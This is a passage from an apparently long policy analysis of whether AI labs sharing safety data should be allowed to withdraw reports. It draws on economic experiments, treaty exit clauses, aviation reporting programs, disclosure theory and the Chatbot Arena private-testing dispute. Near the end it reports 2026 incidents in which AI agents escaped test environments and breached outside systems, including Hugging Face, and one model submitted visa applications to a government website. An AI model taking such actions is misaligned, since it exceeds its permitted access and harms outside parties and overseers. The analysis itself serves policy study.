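| Pays nothing | 98% | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| No bonus | 87% | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Bonus of 2 | 63% | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Bonus of 4 | 30% | 8.1 | 7.2 |

The partnerships that survived easy exit did not do noticeably better, as they should have if exit mainly ended bad ones. With either bonus, participants who could leave earned about a tenth less overall than those who could not. Most of those who left had expected their partner to work hard enough to make staying worthwhile, but they underestimated by 20 to 29 percentage points how likely the partner was to stay. They left first because being left alone was costly.

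In the data-withdrawal game, one member's departure can push others out by creating extra work for them. Gaudeul and colleagues show that an unfounded fear of departure can have a similar effect. But their projects started over each period, so a partner who left took nothing away from past work. They also studied pairs, in which one departure ends all cooperation, while five labs could carry on without a sixth.

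Whether a group survives some members' refusal depends partly on how many members it needs. McEvoy had groups of ten students publicly declare, one at a time, whether they would join a coalition to provide a public good. Coalitions formed in 96 percent of rounds when three members were enough, but in only 62 percent when six were needed. When six were needed, most of the first students to decide opted out, leaving the cost to those who had not yet chosen. These students were declining to join, so the experiment is more relevant to recruiting labs than to labs taking data back.

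### From tokens to companies

In experiments comparing revocable and permanent contributions, the permanent ones generally did as well or better. Their advantage was greatest when the fund carried over from period to period, and it was also clear when the group had to reach a threshold. It is therefore reasonable to expect that a right to withdraw would weaken a long-lived safety database, other things being equal.

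In the experiments of Battaglini, Kurzban, Tan and their colleagues, a token had the same value throughout, and students knew that value before they contributed. The cost of a lab's report, however, can jump after a lawsuit. Without such surprises, a right to withdraw is mainly useful for free riding, so these experiments test the right under the conditions least favorable to it. The students also had to take part, whereas a lab that disliked permanent contributions could refuse to join the pool. These results would not show that loss.

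Labs can also talk to one another, which students in most of these experiments could not. *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment* reports that groups of four who decided continuously over ten minutes had trouble coordinating. When they could communicate freely, the median participant contributed everything, and contributions did not decline over time. That experiment did not compare revocable with permanent contributions, but it suggests that experiments without communication may not reliably predict how six companies whose staff meet regularly would behave.

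On the other hand, lawyers who review every report might keep a lab from being as generous at the start as the students were. The students gave several times the predicted amount in the first period, perhaps out of kindness or optimism, and this added a lot to the permanent funds because it could not be withdrawn. If companies behaved as the Markov equilibrium predicts, a group of three with permanent contributions would still have a larger fund after ten periods than a group with revocable ones, but it would be about 6 times as large instead of 19.

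## Whether a right to withdraw brings in more data

The strongest argument for a right to withdraw is that a lab may never share a report it cannot take back. Those experiments could not test this argument.

### A lab that would otherwise stay out

Suppose a lab gains 1 from sharing a record, perhaps because other members respond with records of their own. The lab also has a 20 percent chance of later losing 8 because it shared the record, for example if the record turns up in a lawsuit. The expected loss is 1.6, so sharing has an expected value of −0.6 and the lab does not share.

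A lab that may withdraw the record when it expects trouble will join if the right to withdraw reduces its expected loss from 1.6 to below 1. The right must therefore avoid more than 37.5 percent of the loss. If it avoided half, sharing would have an expected value of 0.2.

The right may not avoid enough of the loss to persuade a lab to share. If the lab foresees the loss only half the time, and deleting the record then prevents it in 70 percent of cases, the right avoids only 35 percent of the loss and the lab still doesn't share. The threshold also rises if a lab that withdraws a record gives up the benefit of having shared it. Sharing is then worth only 0.8 on average, and the right has to avoid more than half the loss.

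This lab would also join if something other than deletion cut its possible loss from 8 to less than 5, such as a law that kept the report out of court.

### What the pool gains and loses

A lab wants to withdraw the records that have become damaging, and these may well describe its most serious failures. Without them, the shared data makes the labs look safer than they are.

To see when the trade is worth making, suppose six labs could each contribute 100 records. Some are cautious and face the 20 percent risk that a record becomes damaging. The others are confident and face only a 10 percent risk. For them, a permanent contribution has an expected value of 0.2, so they share with or without the right. If withdrawing a record avoids enough of the loss, the right leads the cautious labs to join too, and all six then withdraw every record that becomes damaging.

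| Cautious labs among the six | Permanent contributions: total records | Permanent contributions: damaging records | Right to withdraw: records left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| One | 500 | 50 | 530 |
| Three | 300 | 30 | 510 |

With one cautious lab, the right to withdraw adds 80 ordinary records to the pool but removes all 50 damaging ones, for a net gain of 30. The pool is still less useful if other labs learn more from one damaging record than from 1.6 ordinary ones, which seems likely. With three cautious labs, the right does harm only if a damaging record is worth more than eight ordinary ones.

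The case for the right therefore depends on how many labs would really refuse to contribute data they could not withdraw. The labs' own statements are weak evidence of this, because a confident lab also gains from the right. Avoiding half the loss would raise its expected value from 0.2 to 0.6 per record, so it has an incentive to claim that it would stay out without the right.

The table counts only the records that remain after withdrawals. Other labs may have learned from a damaging record before its author deleted it, and they might never have seen it without the right to withdraw. But members who use a record also tend to copy it.

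Suppose each of the other five labs holds a copy of the data, the rules require them to destroy it on request, and a single surviving copy is enough to cause the full loss. If the labs comply independently, each must be about 82 percent likely to destroy its copy for the right to avoid 37.5 percent of the expected loss. Admitting more labs makes the pool more useful, but it also makes the right to withdraw less reliable because more copies have to be destroyed. With 20 other labs, each would have to be about 95 percent likely to destroy its copy.

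A pool could ease this problem if its members kept only the technical lesson from the start, and not the full document. Engineers at other labs need to know how a safeguard failed and what fixed it, while a plaintiff would rather have the account of who knew about the failure and when. If members never kept that account, there would be fewer legally damaging copies to destroy and less need for a right to withdraw.

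### Treaties that countries can leave

Governments face a similar choice when they write treaties. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) examined clauses that let a country leave a treaty unilaterally, usually by giving notice and without having to explain why. Helfer argues that, all else being equal, more countries will join a treaty with such a clause, and they may accept deeper commitments, because they can leave if the treaty turns out badly.

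The same clauses can weaken cooperation later. Countries may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Even countries that want to cooperate have less reason to spend money complying with a treaty that their partners may soon abandon.

This second effect could harm a safety pool before anyone withdrew data. Suppose a lab could spend 3 on building tests from other labs' near-miss reports, and the tests would be worth 4 if the reports stayed in the pool but nothing if they were withdrawn. The lab would not build the tests if it thought the chance of withdrawal was above 25 percent.

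Countries occasionally leave treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004. Of the treaties concluded after 1945, 3.5 percent had lost at least one member, compared with 14 percent of those concluded in the first five years after the war. Some of these withdrawals were routine, as when a country replaced an old treaty with a revised one. But the count leaves out threats to leave, which can change a treaty even if no country withdraws.

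Exit clauses may plausibly have increased membership, but these figures do not establish that they did. Helfer's count excludes treaties that forbid withdrawal or have no exit clause, so it has no comparison group. The low rate of exit may mean that countries join only the treaties they expect to keep, or that they stay because leaving would hurt them.

Leaving a treaty also differs from deleting data because it ends only a country's future obligations. The country still has to answer for obligations and violations that arose before it left, and it loses its place in negotiations and in any arrangement for sharing information. A lab that deleted one report would withdraw information it had already shared, and it might keep its membership and full access to everyone else's reports. Deletion could therefore undo more than treaty exit does, and the member could lose less by it, so the rarity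 of treaty exits is weak evidence that labs would seldom delete.

Some countries have left international organizations to put pressure on them. The United States, for example, quit the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, in the 1970s and 1980s, and later rejoined both. A lab could likewise put pressure on a data pool that depended on it by leaving, and then return on better terms.

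Helfer also points out that countries joining a treaty can often attach reservations, which let them decline particular obligations while accepting the rest. A lab might similarly join a data pool on condition that it never has to share incidents under litigation. It would then have less need to delete records later, but the other members would never see the incidents it held back.

### Escaping a rule without leaving

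Trade agreements often contain an escape clause, which is milder than a right to withdraw. It lets a country temporarily suspend a concession, for instance by raising a tariff to protect a struggling industry, without breaking or leaving the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two governments that gain from low trade barriers but cannot predict how hard their own industries will press for protection.

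In every period, each government learns how strong the pressure at home is. It can then keep its barriers low, raise them and accept the agreed penalty for escape, or raise them and refuse the penalty. If it refuses, the other government stops cooperating for good. A government escapes when its gain from raising barriers exceeds the penalty, provided the penalty is smaller than the value it places on continued cooperation.

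The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. Continued cooperation is worth 6 to the government, and raising barriers would gain it 1 in a normal period, 4 in a hard one and 10 in a crisis. For simplicity, the value of cooperation stays at 6 whatever the price.

| Price of escape | Normal period | Hard period | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| 3 | Complies | Escapes | Escapes |
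| 5 | Complies | Complies | Escapes |
| 8 | Complies | Complies | Ends cooperation |

If the penalty for using the escape clause is 0.5, the government uses it all the time and the agreement achieves almost nothing. A penalty of 8 works no better than having no escape clause, since the first crisis ends cooperation. At 5, the government complies except in a crisis, and the agreement survives. Rosendorff and Milner prove that an escape clause with a suitable penalty leaves both countries at least as well off as they would be with no escape clause.

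They also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. Countries that expect to be bound by the terms forever have reason to bargain hard over them, sometimes for so long that cooperation never starts. If they can deviate later by accepting a penalty, the initial terms matter less. A lab's lawyers might likewise spend less time on the wording of a pool's agreement if a mistake could be corrected afterwards.

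Rosendorff and Milner support the theory with examples and leave a systematic test to others. Nearly all trade agreements have some form of escape clause, while the Strategic Arms Limitation agreements had none, which fits the idea that governments want more flexibility where domestic pressure is harder to predict. Governments' use of the clauses also seems to depend on how burdensome they are. The United States opened 92 cases under its main safeguard law between 1975 and 1990, and 13 industries obtained protection. Governments worldwide invoked antidumping rules, which Rosendorff and Milner regard as a less burdensome form of escape, more than 2,000 times after 1970. The two counts cover different countries and years, so the comparison is only suggestive.

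A lab facing a lawsuit resembles a government facing a sudden demand for protection. But a country that uses its escape returns to full compliance once the pressure has passed, whereas a lab that deletes a report removes it permanently. The closest equivalent in a safety pool would be a withdrawal that ended with the lawsuit. Letting labs delete reports freely corresponds to the top row of the table, where the government uses its escape even in normal times.

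### How airline employees report their own mistakes

American aviation offers evidence from actual safety data. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), airline employees report safety problems, including their own mistakes. The airline, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and usually a union sign an agreement, and a committee with one representative from each reviews the reports. In return for candor, employees are largely protected from punishment, except in cases such as crime, drug or alcohol use, and deliberate falsification.

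FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2002) gives an example of an error that such a report can reveal. Air traffic control clears a pilot to climb to 10,000 feet, but the pilot levels off at 11,000 because of a wrong entry in the flight computer. The pilot's own report is the only evidence of the error. The committee recommends training, and the FAA takes no action against the pilot.

Aviation Safety Action Program agreements are voluntary, and any party may leave them. The FAA revised the rules in *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), which replaced the 2002 version. The table compares the two versions' main terms on leaving and on what happens to the data.

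| | 2002 rules | 2020 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Any party, at any time | Any party, at any time and for any reason |
| If the parties do nothing | The program needs renewal every two years | The program continues, with a review every two years |
| Data already collected | The program's terms still govern reports in progress when it ends | The airline should keep safety information for at least two years |

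The withdrawal clauses in both versions let a party leave the program but do not provide for removing reports from it. The 2002 rules also protect people who reported while the program was running. If a union left on Monday, the committee would still have to handle Sunday's report under the old terms. A pool of labs could likewise let a member stop contributing while keeping the original restrictions on how its old reports are used.

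### Programs that lapsed

Pilots at four airlines used their right to leave safety reporting programs. Delta's pilots ended their program in December 2006, and those at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways let theirs lapse when the agreements came up for renewal in late 2008. According to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009), all the airlines and unions said they supported the programs but disagreed over when an airline could penalize a pilot who had admitted a mistake in a report.

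Most of the programs came back. Delta and its pilots agreed on a revised program in January 2009, after more than two years without one. Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009) announced the return of American's program in March. In May, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009) listed the US Airways program as re-established and American's as still in progress, and did not mention a return at Comair.

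Withdrawal was uncommon, but it halted the reporting programs for pilots at several of the country's largest airlines. The inspector general counted 66 pilot agreements in January 2009, so the four lapses were a small share of the total. AeroSafety World gives no figure for the reports that pilots didn't file as a result. Some pilots may have used the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a separate channel that NASA runs.

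A right to delete reports would probably not have prevented the lapses. The inspector general found that pilots and airlines disagreed over whether an airline could discipline a pilot for an event it had learned about independently of the report. Deleting the report would not have protected the pilot in that case. Many pilots also saw extra simulator training as punishment, according to their union, and a committee could recommend it as soon as it read the report.

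The pilots wrote the reports themselves, and they stopped because they feared what might happen to them. Labs that share their engineers' accounts of an incident could face the same problem. An engineer who expects a manager to punish candor will write a less candid report, whether or not the company can withdraw it later.

The lapses also started an argument about renewal. Under the old rules, a program expired every two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to continue. William Voss, who led the independent Flight Safety Foundation, thought this made the programs "far too fragile". Billy Nolen, a safety manager at American, believed the problems would probably not have arisen without the renewal requirement. Rory Kay of the Air Line Pilots Association disagreed, arguing that the programs rest on trust, which new people have to build again.

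The 2020 rules follow Voss on renewal but keep the right to exit. A party that wants to end a program now has to act, whereas before it could simply decline to sign. This may matter a good deal in a labor dispute, when refusing to sign is an easy way to apply pressure. It is unclear whether the lapses led to the change, which came more than a decade later.

ASAP grew even though participants could easily leave, and perhaps because they could. American Airlines set up the first program in 1994. By January 2009 there were 172 agreements at 73 airlines, and the FAA's *N 8900.542* (2020) refers to more than 900 programs established by March 2020, a cumulative figure that may include programs that have since ended. It is hard to tell whether the right to withdraw contributed to this growth, because no comparable group of airlines had to commit permanently and reporting also became safer for employees.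 In October 2015, for example, the FAA stopped issuing even mild administrative penalties for reports that a committee had accepted.

Protection from punishment may bring in more data than a right to withdraw. The Flight Safety Foundation and others estimated that about 98 percent of the information from voluntary disclosure programs would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. The Foundation was campaigning for legal protection at the time, so the figure is best read as an informed guess by an interested party.

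However, a federal judge did uphold an order to release Comair's ASAP reports after one of the airline's jets crashed in Kentucky in 2006, killing 49 people. Fear of this kind of loss keeps the cautious lab in the example out of the pool. Leaving the program would not protect an airline from it, because the reports already in its files would remain there.

### Pooling data while airlines keep control

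Individual airlines collect ASAP reports and keep the records. That control seems to have made them more willing to collect reports, but it also made the reports less useful to everyone else. Confidentiality provisions prevented the inspector general's auditors from examining the airlines' ASAP data. The FAA received quarterly summaries that typically gave the number of reports but not their subjects, and it could not use them to identify national trends. The FAA blamed a lack of funding and the airlines' concern for protecting their data.

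In October 2007, a larger program called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) began to fill this gap. It combines ASAP reports with data recorded during flights, air traffic records and weather information. According to a paper published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, a board that includes airlines and labor groups governs the program, and ASIAS analysts work under agreements with the database owners.

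ASIAS reports that seven airlines signed up in 2007, although MITRE, the nonprofit research organization that helps to run the program, puts the number that initially agreed to share data at four. Membership then grew quickly:

- 42 stakeholders in 2012, a count that may include organizations other than airlines
- 45 airlines and 15 business aviation operators in August 2015, according to the Flight Safety Foundation
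- more than 275 stakeholders in 2025, including over 220 operators of airliners, private aircraft and helicopters

Part of this growth came from admitting new kinds of members. Private aviation joined in 2013 and helicopter operators in 2020. Members also agreed to share more over time. In 2015, eight years after the program started, they first allowed analysts to combine different sources of data about the same flight. That sequence resembles the one described by the theory of gradual sharing, in which members risk a little at a time.

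Factors other than the airlines' control over their data could also explain all this. Joining is free. ASIAS guarantees that it will use sensitive information only to advance safety, and since 2010 members have been able to compare their own performance with an anonymous average. Business Aviation Insider's *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017) emphasizes MITRE's role as a trusted third party that holds the data and is neither a competitor nor a regulator.

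ASIAS's published history does not mention withdrawal or give the number of members that have left, so it is unclear whether an airline that leaves can also remove its old data. The program is good evidence that competitors will pool sensitive safety data on favorable terms, but it does not show whether those terms must include a right to delete.

### Reports that nobody can take back

NASA's reporting system suggests that people will share safety information even when they cannot realistically withdraw it. Since 1975, it has accepted voluntary reports from pilots, controllers and other aviation workers. Analysts remove identifying details and add the reports to a public database. Deleting a report later would achieve little because anyone could already have copied it, yet the system is still running and now supplies data to ASIAS.

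Contributors to the aviation reporting system gave up control over the text of their reports in exchange for anonymity. Thousands of pilots might have leveled off at the wrong altitude, so a report of such an error does not reveal who wrote it. A pool of six labs offers far less anonymity, and the labs that most need a right to withdraw would be those whose reports would be recognizable however heavily they were edited.

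## Selective withdrawal of evaluation results and incident reports

Ding and colleagues analyze a game in which users choose at random which data to withdraw. A lab would have little reason to do that, because it gains almost nothing by deleting a test that its model passed, while deleting a failure removes evidence that a plaintiff, journalist or customer could use against it. If labs withdraw records selectively, based on what they show, the remaining records no longer represent what happened.

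Suppose a pool holds 200 evaluation results, of which 40 (20 percent) are failures, and labs withdraw 20 results, leaving 90 percent of the pool. If they choose the 20 at random, they will remove 4 failures on average. That leaves 36 failures among 180 results, which is still 20 percent, though chance could move the rate by a point or two. If they withdraw only failures, 20 remain among 180 results and the rate falls to 11 percent.

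Labs would have to remove about 182 of the 200 results at random to cause a typical error of the same size. Even that would be less misleading, because anyone with only 18 results would know not to rely on them much. But someone who mistook the 180 results left after selective withdrawal for a fair sample would calculate a 95 percent confidence interval of 6.5 to 16 percent for the true rate.

Rare failures are even easier to hide. If five of the 40 failures have the same unusual cause, a lab can conceal that cause by deleting those five records. If labs delete 20 records at random, the chance of deleting all five is about 1 in 160,000.

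Labs already choose which test results to publish. *GardenBench* (2026) observes that language model companies often report their own evaluations selectively. They may not intend to mislead anyone. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined models that turn text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. Most of the developers had reported scores above their models' median across plausible wordings of the instructions. A developer could get such a score by reporting the result for the wording that had worked best during development.

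### One published score from 27 variants

The closest direct evidence on withdrawn AI evaluations comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard since renamed Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. Labs could test unreleased models there under anonymous labels, see the scores and choose not to publish them.

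Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find the private tests, they collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The paper's later conference abstract describes one provider that tested 27 variants and then made only one model public, which ranked second.

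Meta's public entry also caused a dispute. Arena said that Meta had customized the model to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Singh and colleagues could not see the unpublished scores, so nobody outside Meta and Arena knows how much Meta gained by choosing which scores to publish. They simulated the possible gain, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. A summary gives about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. In their experiment on the real leaderboard, two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the authors work for Cohere, which made these models and competes on the leaderboard.

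The operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary. In the operators' own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fell to zero as new votes came in. They also denied favoring large labs, pointing out that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could use it. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes picking a variant that is better, which the operators consider part of a benchmark's job, from picking one that was lucky.

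### How much of the gain is luck

Suppose a lab tests 27 variants that are all equally good. Their scores will still differ, because each is based on a limited number of votes. The standard deviation measures this spread. Each variant has a 2.5 percent chance of scoring at least about two standard deviations above its true level. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.975²⁷, or about 50 percent. On average, the best score is two standard deviations too high.

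The size of this effect in points depends on the number of votes. The identical copies in the experiment had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. The best of 27 such scores would be about 21 points too high. The operators' estimate of 11 points for the best of 50 implies a standard deviation of about 5, which would make the best of 27 about 10 points too high. The two sides' evidence on luck is therefore compatible if the copies had received fewer votes than the operators assumed. Chance alone would also often produce a gap as large as the 17 points between the copies.

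On the leaderboard, the effect of luck on a model's score fades because visitors keep voting after its release. A lucky result on a fixed safety test isn't corrected unless someone runs the test again. Suppose each of 27 equally safe variants fails to block 10 percent of attacks in the long run, and a lab tests each one on a different random set of 100 attacks. The variant with the best result will on average let through fewer than five. If the lab then deletes the other 26 results, the failure rate in the pool will on average be less than half the true rate.

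Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. LMArena promised a milder change. If a lab had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the site would mark its score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, every model first tested anonymously had its score marked preliminary until it had enough new votes, which reduces the effect of luck. A lab also cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun. But labs may still test several unreleased variants and withdraw any of them, and the site sends those scores, including the unfavorable ones, only to the lab.

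Labs also gained from tests they never published. Arena shares conversations with the lab whose model took part, and when Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of users' prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. This is a form of free riding, since the labs learned from the public's votes without the public finding out anything about the withdrawn models.

The leaderboard's hidden scores were never public, but members of a safety pool may remember a record after it is deleted. Selective withdrawal would therefore mainly mislead companies that joined after the deletion and researchers who saw only the pool's totals.

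### When readers assume the worst

Economists have a strong argument that selective withdrawal should fail if readers can see it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller who knows how many apples are in a box and cannot lie about it. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the full number.

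*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product. If buyers can tell that he is withholding something, they assume it is unfavorable, so he reveals everything relevant.

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, uses students' grades to show how the pressure to disclose builds. In the example, grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 disclose theirs, the rest average 2.9, so anyone above 2.9 gains by disclosing too. The average of those who still don't disclose then drops to 2.45, which gives more students a reason to disclose, and this continues until almost everyone has done so.

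Suppose readers know that labs have withdrawn 20 of the 200 results in the pool. If readers assume that all 20 were failures, they add them to the 20 failures that remain and get the true failure rate, 40 out of 200, so the labs have gained nothing. If the labs had instead withdrawn 20 successes for some innocent reason, the same assumption would lead readers to estimate a failure rate of 30 percent, and the labs would want to put the successes back.

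However, readers can recover only the number of failures in this way. An engineer who correctly guesses that the missing records were failures still doesn't know which safeguards failed or how to fix them. Grossman and Milgrom wanted to know what buyers would pay, and a correct estimate of quality is enough for that, but users of a safety pool also need those details.

### Why suspicion may not be enough

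Milgrom's result depends on readers being able to check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". If labs can withdraw records without trace, readers cannot tell whether 20 failures were removed from the pool or were never in it. Milgrom mentions, but does not explore, the possibility that buyers don't know how many facts the salesman has. The paper does show that when buyers can take in only a limited number of facts, the salesman may report just the most favorable ones. A regulator with time to read only ten of a lab's results might face the same problem.

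Withdrawals that everyone sees can also mislead if some labs withdraw for innocent reasons. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. In Dye's model, as Smith presents it, some managers have no news and cannot prove it. Investors who hear nothing can't tell these managers from those with bad news, so they don't assume the worst.

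The same mathematics applies to a pool if some labs must withdraw a result whatever it shows. Let *p* be the proportion of such labs. Every other lab compares its own score with the average that readers should expect of a withdrawn result, and withdraws if its own is lower. When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the cutoff is

*cutoff = 100√p / (1 + √p)*

| Labs with an innocent reason | Scores that other labs withdraw | Share of all results withdrawn |
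|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% |
| 1% | Below 9 | 10% |
| 10% | Below 24 | 32% |
| 20% | Below 31 | 45% |

If 20 percent of labs have an innocent reason to withdraw a result, the results withdrawn for that reason have an average score of 50, and the other withdrawn results average about 15. Readers who cannot tell the two apart should expect a withdrawn score to be about 31, so a lab that withdraws a score of 5 looks much safer than it is. Even if only 1 percent of labs have an innocent reason, the other labs can hide scores in the worst 9 percent.

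A burden on labs that leave results in the pool has a similar effect. If the burden is equivalent to losing 10 points for every lab, labs withdraw all scores below 20. Readers then expect a withdrawn score to be 10, which is also what a lab with a score of 20 would have left after subtracting the burden.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, combine the two explanations. In their model, each sender privately knows its own cost of disclosure, which may include the risk of litigation, and an innocent reason is a cost so high that no sender facing it would disclose. They show that everyone may still disclose despite such costs if extremely bad outcomes are common enough, because silence then looks so damaging. They also tested the model on companies' earnings forecasts, where managers disclosed a good deal of bad news, which costs that differ between firms can explain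 but a single shared cost cannot. Labs with little legal exposure might likewise leave their failures in the pool, which would make a withdrawal weaker evidence of what the record showed.

Labs could easily find acceptable reasons to withdraw safety data. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers how outside evaluators could publish reviews of labs, cites limits on redaction that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. A lab could redact material that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable. An unfavorable finding may well fall into one of the permitted categories, however. A report of a serious jailbreak, for example, is sensitive for security reasons because the failure was serious.

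Real readers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people chose whether to reveal private information. They revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and many recipients were not suspicious enough when information was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Members of a safety pool might rarely get such feedback, because they would seldom find out what a deleted record contained.

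Finally, suspicion deters a lab from withdrawing a report only if the lab cares what the pool's other members think. A lab that deletes a report to keep it out of court may accept that they will all assume the worst.

### Which records others can replace

Outsiders can check some withdrawn results by repeating the test. *GardenBench* mentions that Google reported a score of 71.8 percent for a Gemini model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, while other researchers measured 65.22 percent. Differences in how the test was run might explain the gap, but the researchers could discover it only because they had access to the model and the questions. Their result would have remained even if Google had withdrawn its own.

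This works only while others can obtain both the test and the model. Only the lab can retest a variant it never released, as the Arena case shows, or a model it has retired from public use. Some safety tests also require a version of the model without its usual safeguards, which a lab might not give to outsiders.

An incident report is harder to replace than an evaluation result because the incident happened once, in particular circumstances. When Anthropic's model submitted visa applications to the State Department, the department presumably had a record of receiving them, but only Anthropic's logs could show what the model had been told to do, what it did before it reached the real website, and when the engineers noticed. If a near miss never leaves the lab, nobody outside has a record of it.

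If a lab withdraws an incident report, other labs could try to provoke the same failure in their own models, if they knew what to look for. But if the failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, they would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. They would still not learn how often it had happened in real use or which safeguard had stopped it.

| Record withdrawn | Who could replace it | What the others would still lack |
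|---|---|---|
| Result of a public test on a model still on offer | Anyone who can pay for the test | Perhaps the original settings |
| Result for an unreleased or retired model | The lab, if it has kept the model | The result itself |
| Jailbreak | Any member that copied or rediscovers it | Usually little |
| Incident that affected outsiders | Those affected, but only in part | What happened inside the lab |
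| Near miss inside a lab | The lab, from its logs | Everything they had not already copied |

After a lab withdraws a near-miss report, even the lab may be unable to replace it if it has since deleted its logs or the engineers involved have left. Otherwise, the information stays unavailable until the lab chooses to share it again.

Near-miss reports are also the records whose absence is hardest to notice. Anyone who knows that a standard test exists can ask why a lab's result is missing, and perhaps run the test again. But outsiders don't know how many near misses a lab has had, so if the pool keeps no trace of withdrawals, a newcomer has no reason to suspect that a report is missing.

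## Regulators as members of the pool

A lab that reads a rival's incident report can stop sharing with that rival or try to win its customers, while a regulator can fine the rival, sue it or demand the records behind the report. Leaving a report in the pool can therefore become much riskier for a lab after it has contributed the report.

### A member that can punish

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab gains 1 by reporting an incident to an agency, perhaps through technical help, and the agency gains 4 from what it learns. After reading the report, the agency can also open a case, in which case it gains another 3 and the lab loses 6. The agency does better by opening the case, because it gets 7 instead of 4. A lab that foresees this expects to lose 5 by reporting, so it stays silent and both get nothing. If the agency could bind itself in advance not to open a case, the lab would gain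 1 and the agency 4.

A right to withdraw would not solve this problem. By the time the lab wants its report back, the agency has read it and knows which internal records to demand.

An agency that expects many more reports has a reason not to open a case. If labs would stop reporting for good after the first case, and the discount factor is 0.9, an agency that opens a case worth 3 would lose future reports worth 36 today. But the agency that learns from reports may not be the one that brings cases, so agencies can free ride on one another's restraint, much as labs free ride on one another's reports. If each report is worth 0.2 to an enforcement agency and 3.8 to a technical agency, future reports are worth 1.8 to the enforcement agency, which is less than the 3 it gains from the case, so it opens the case.

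Silence is also risky, because the agency may find out anyway. If the lab would lose 10 when the agency discovered a concealed incident, it does better to report whenever the chance of discovery is above 50 percent. That chance is high if a model has entered another company's computers, since the other company has its own records. It is close to zero for a near miss that never left the lab. Labs therefore have more reason to report incidents that regulators could learn about elsewhere.

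### What followed the disclosures of 2026

In 2026, several AI agents entered outside systems during tests. OpenAI's agents, for example, breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of such incidents from independent researchers, the labs themselves, the breached companies, and government evaluators.

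Only one government response has a documented link to a particular disclosure. On October 9, Anthropic told the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, about the visa applications and other incidents. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the task force responded the same day with a statement that cited the disclosure and told all labs that notifying the government and repairing the damage was "not optional". The task force also expected Anthropic to inform the public and help anyone harmed. The disclosure led to new demands on Anthropic and its competitors, but no announced penalty.

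The link to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is weaker. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The investigation had begun that summer, so Anthropic's October disclosure cannot have started it. Earlier disclosures may have contributed, but there is no public evidence of what prompted the investigation.

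In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the same two companies, perhaps within the month. Both had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The disclosures and the planned investigations concern the same kind of event, but the Commission might have learned of it from the companies that the agents hacked.

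OpenAI also faces a private class action in San Francisco alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated a computer-access law, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering. A lab deciding in December whether to share a report would have to expect more legal trouble than in the spring, whatever caused the investigations.

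### Whether the law lets a lab take a report back

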